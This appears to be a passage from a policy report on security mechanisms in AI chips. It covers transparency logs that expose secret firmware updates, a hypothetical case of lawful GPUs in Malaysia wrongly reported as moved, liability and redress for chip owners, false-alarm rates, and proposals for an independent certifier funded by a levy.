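The vendor can do this with code that it shows only to a laboratory. British officials wanted it for every Huawei product in the country, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The test doesn't protect against a sabotaged compiler, because auditors who all use that compiler will get the same sabotaged binary. Repeating the test with a compiler from another source reduces that risk.

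### How a transparency log exposes a secret update

Auditors can check only the binaries they know about. A vendor could pass every review of version 5, then sign a different binary for one customer. Attackers have already abused trust in official updates. *Contour* (2017) recounts how the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, used a rogue Microsoft certificate to pass as a routine Microsoft update.

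*Papaya* (2021) uses a transparency log, the append-only public record described in section 2, to stop devices from trusting server software that auditors have had no chance to examine. Adapted to firmware for an AI chip, the method would work like this:

1. Before releasing new firmware, the vendor sends its hash to the log.
2. The log's operator combines the entries in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one number, the root hash, is left. Changing any entry would change the root hash.
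3. The operator signs and publishes the root hash.
4. The vendor sends the chip the signed firmware and an inclusion proof, which contains the other hashes needed to get from that firmware's entry to the root. A log with a million entries needs only about 20 of them, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.
5. The chip hashes the firmware, recalculates the root and compares it with the signed one. If they differ, it rejects the firmware.
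6. Auditors watch the log and question any entry that the vendor hasn't explained.

Suppose Nvidia signs a special version that shuts down one customer's chips. If it leaves this version out of the log, the chips will reject it. If it logs the version, auditors will see an unexplained hash. Nvidia could instead get the log's operator to show that customer a false list with a different root hash. The customer can discover this by comparing root hashes with other people, and would then have two contradictory statements signed by the operator.

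*Contour* warns that an attacker who controls the customer's connection could block the comparison, and that the malicious update could disable the software that performs it. It proposes using the Bitcoin blockchain to keep a device from installing the update. Alternatively, the chip could accept a root hash only if several independent witnesses have also signed it. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) tested a log on two years of software updates and argues that monitoring services can use such a log to detect targeted backdoors.

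Even a perfect firmware log leaves a lot hidden. If the firmware is closed, auditors see a hash but can't tell what the firmware does. They may also miss a trap in the version that everyone receives, such as an instruction to stop if the chip's serial number is on a hidden list. A vendor can also refuse one customer a licence, revoke its certificate or record the wrong location without issuing new firmware. The vendor could log licences and revocations too, but would have to disguise customers' names to protect their business.

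Existing AI chips check only the vendor's signature when they start, so they wouldn't require an inclusion proof showing that the firmware is in the log. A verifier could still reject attestations from unlogged firmware, which would expose the secret version after installation.

### A lawful chip reported as moved

Audits reduce failures, but somebody still has to answer for those that remain. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, observes that one party often pays for protection while another carries the risk of failure. Several parties have something at stake in a mechanism on an AI chip:

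- the state that relies on its reports and may accuse an honest company or miss a smuggler;
- the chip's owner, who may lose a supplier or the use of the chip;
- the cloud customer, whose work may stop;
- the host country, whose hospitals and businesses may depend on the data centre;
- the public, which pays for enforcement and is supposed to benefit from it.

Lawful chips have already failed attestation by mistake. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's repair process permanently turned off a faulty section of memory so that the chip could stay in use. This changed the chip's measurements in a way that older drivers didn't recognise, according to Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory*. Nobody had tampered with the chips, and installing a newer driver fixed the problem.

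Suppose something similar happens to 64 newer GPUs in Johor, Malaysia, under a law that requires location checks. The verifier rejects the chips' signed replies. Because it has no valid proof that they are in Johor, it reports them as moved, although they have never left their racks.

If Nvidia runs the mechanism, Nvidia and the owner learn of the problem first. The owner can invite inspectors to look at the chips, but only Nvidia can explain the failed measurement, correct its approved list and withdraw the report. A second opinion may not be independent, because even Intel's attestation service relies on Nvidia (see section 2). The Malaysian government might hear about the problem only when American officials start asking questions, and the cloud customers might find out only when they lose access.

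The owner would probably bear most of the loss. If the GPUs normally rent for $3 an hour each, leaving all 64 idle would cost about $4,600 a day, and losing Nvidia as a supplier far more. The owner could sue Nvidia, but suppliers' contracts usually limit such claims, and Nvidia would hold much of the evidence. The June draft of the Chip Security Act requires no independent audit of the mechanism and gives the owner no procedure for contesting a supplier's decision (see section 3).

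Bank customers have had the same difficulty. In cases that Murdoch and colleagues dealt with, banks blamed customers for card payments they said they hadn't made, and sometimes accused them of fraud. The banks asked courts to rely on the certification of their systems but often withheld the reports, so the customers' experts couldn't look for gaps. One card terminal, from which a criminal could intercept data with a paperclip, was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation but had never gone through the government body that issues certificates. An accused chip owner should therefore get the challenge, the signed reply, the timings and the audit reports, not just the verdict.

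With an open mechanism, the owner's engineers could run the check themselves and find the measurement that caused the failure. They could send the evidence to BIS, the Malaysian government and their customers, who could all repeat the check. But if only the root of trust is open, the engineers might still need Nvidia to explain the memory repair. The correction could also take longer, since several key holders might have to approve it.

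Compensation could be harder to get from an open project. OpenTitan and Caliptra use the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers no warranty and excludes contributors' liability for most losses. Some open projects are little more than a code repository and a committee, so a chip's owner might have nobody to sue. The EU's new product liability directive would not help a company that owns chips, because only individuals can claim under it. The owner would still have any rights the seller had agreed to, and the Apache licence allows a seller to offer its own warranty. A government that required an open mechanism could insist that an insured company or public body run the servers and take responsibility for their reports.

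The state relying on the reports needs to know how often they are wrong. Suppose a system covers a million chips, of which 500 have moved. If it catches all 500 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and two-thirds of the flagged chips are where they should be. An alarm should then lead to an inspection, not a penalty. Whoever runs the system could publish the number of alarms and mistakes without naming any owner, which would let the public judge whether the system works.

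Deliberate misuse is harder to put right, because the people responsible may hide it. A transparency log can give the owner proof of a secret update, and separate signatures from each key holder can show who approved it. But if a government ordered the update, the key holders could argue that they were obeying the law, and a foreign owner might find no court willing to hear the case.

### An independent certifier

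One remedy is a certifier that neither the vendor nor a single government controls. TCA's *Building Governance-Support Systems for Global AI Governance* proposes a Trustless Computing Certification Body to set standards for highly secure systems, including flexHEGs. Ordinary citizens would serve as witnesses and jurors. The idea comes from a four-page grant application, and TCA's public account doesn't explain how the jurors would judge a chip or who would fund the work long term. Citizens could usefully watch a key ceremony like ICANN's, but they would need experts to tell them whether a circuit leaks secrets.

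A more conventional certifier could choose the laboratories itself and pay them from a levy on chips, so vendors could no longer pick a lenient one. A levy of $10 per chip on a million chips a year would raise $10 million, enough to employ 50 people at $200,000 each, slightly more people than the Huawei centre employed. But the certifier would still need access to vendors' code, which a vendor's home government could block.

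Somebody would also have to check the certifier. Under the EU scheme, a body that issues high-level certificates must undergo peer assessment at least every five years, and ENISA publishes the report. Liability is harder to settle, because a certifier that had to pay for every mistake might reject sound designs or find no insurer, but if it were immune, an owner harmed by a bad certificate would have no claim against it. The levy could pay for a fund to compensate owners up to a fixed amount without making them prove who was at fault. The certifier should not hold any of the signing keys, because it would then be auditing updates it had helped approve.
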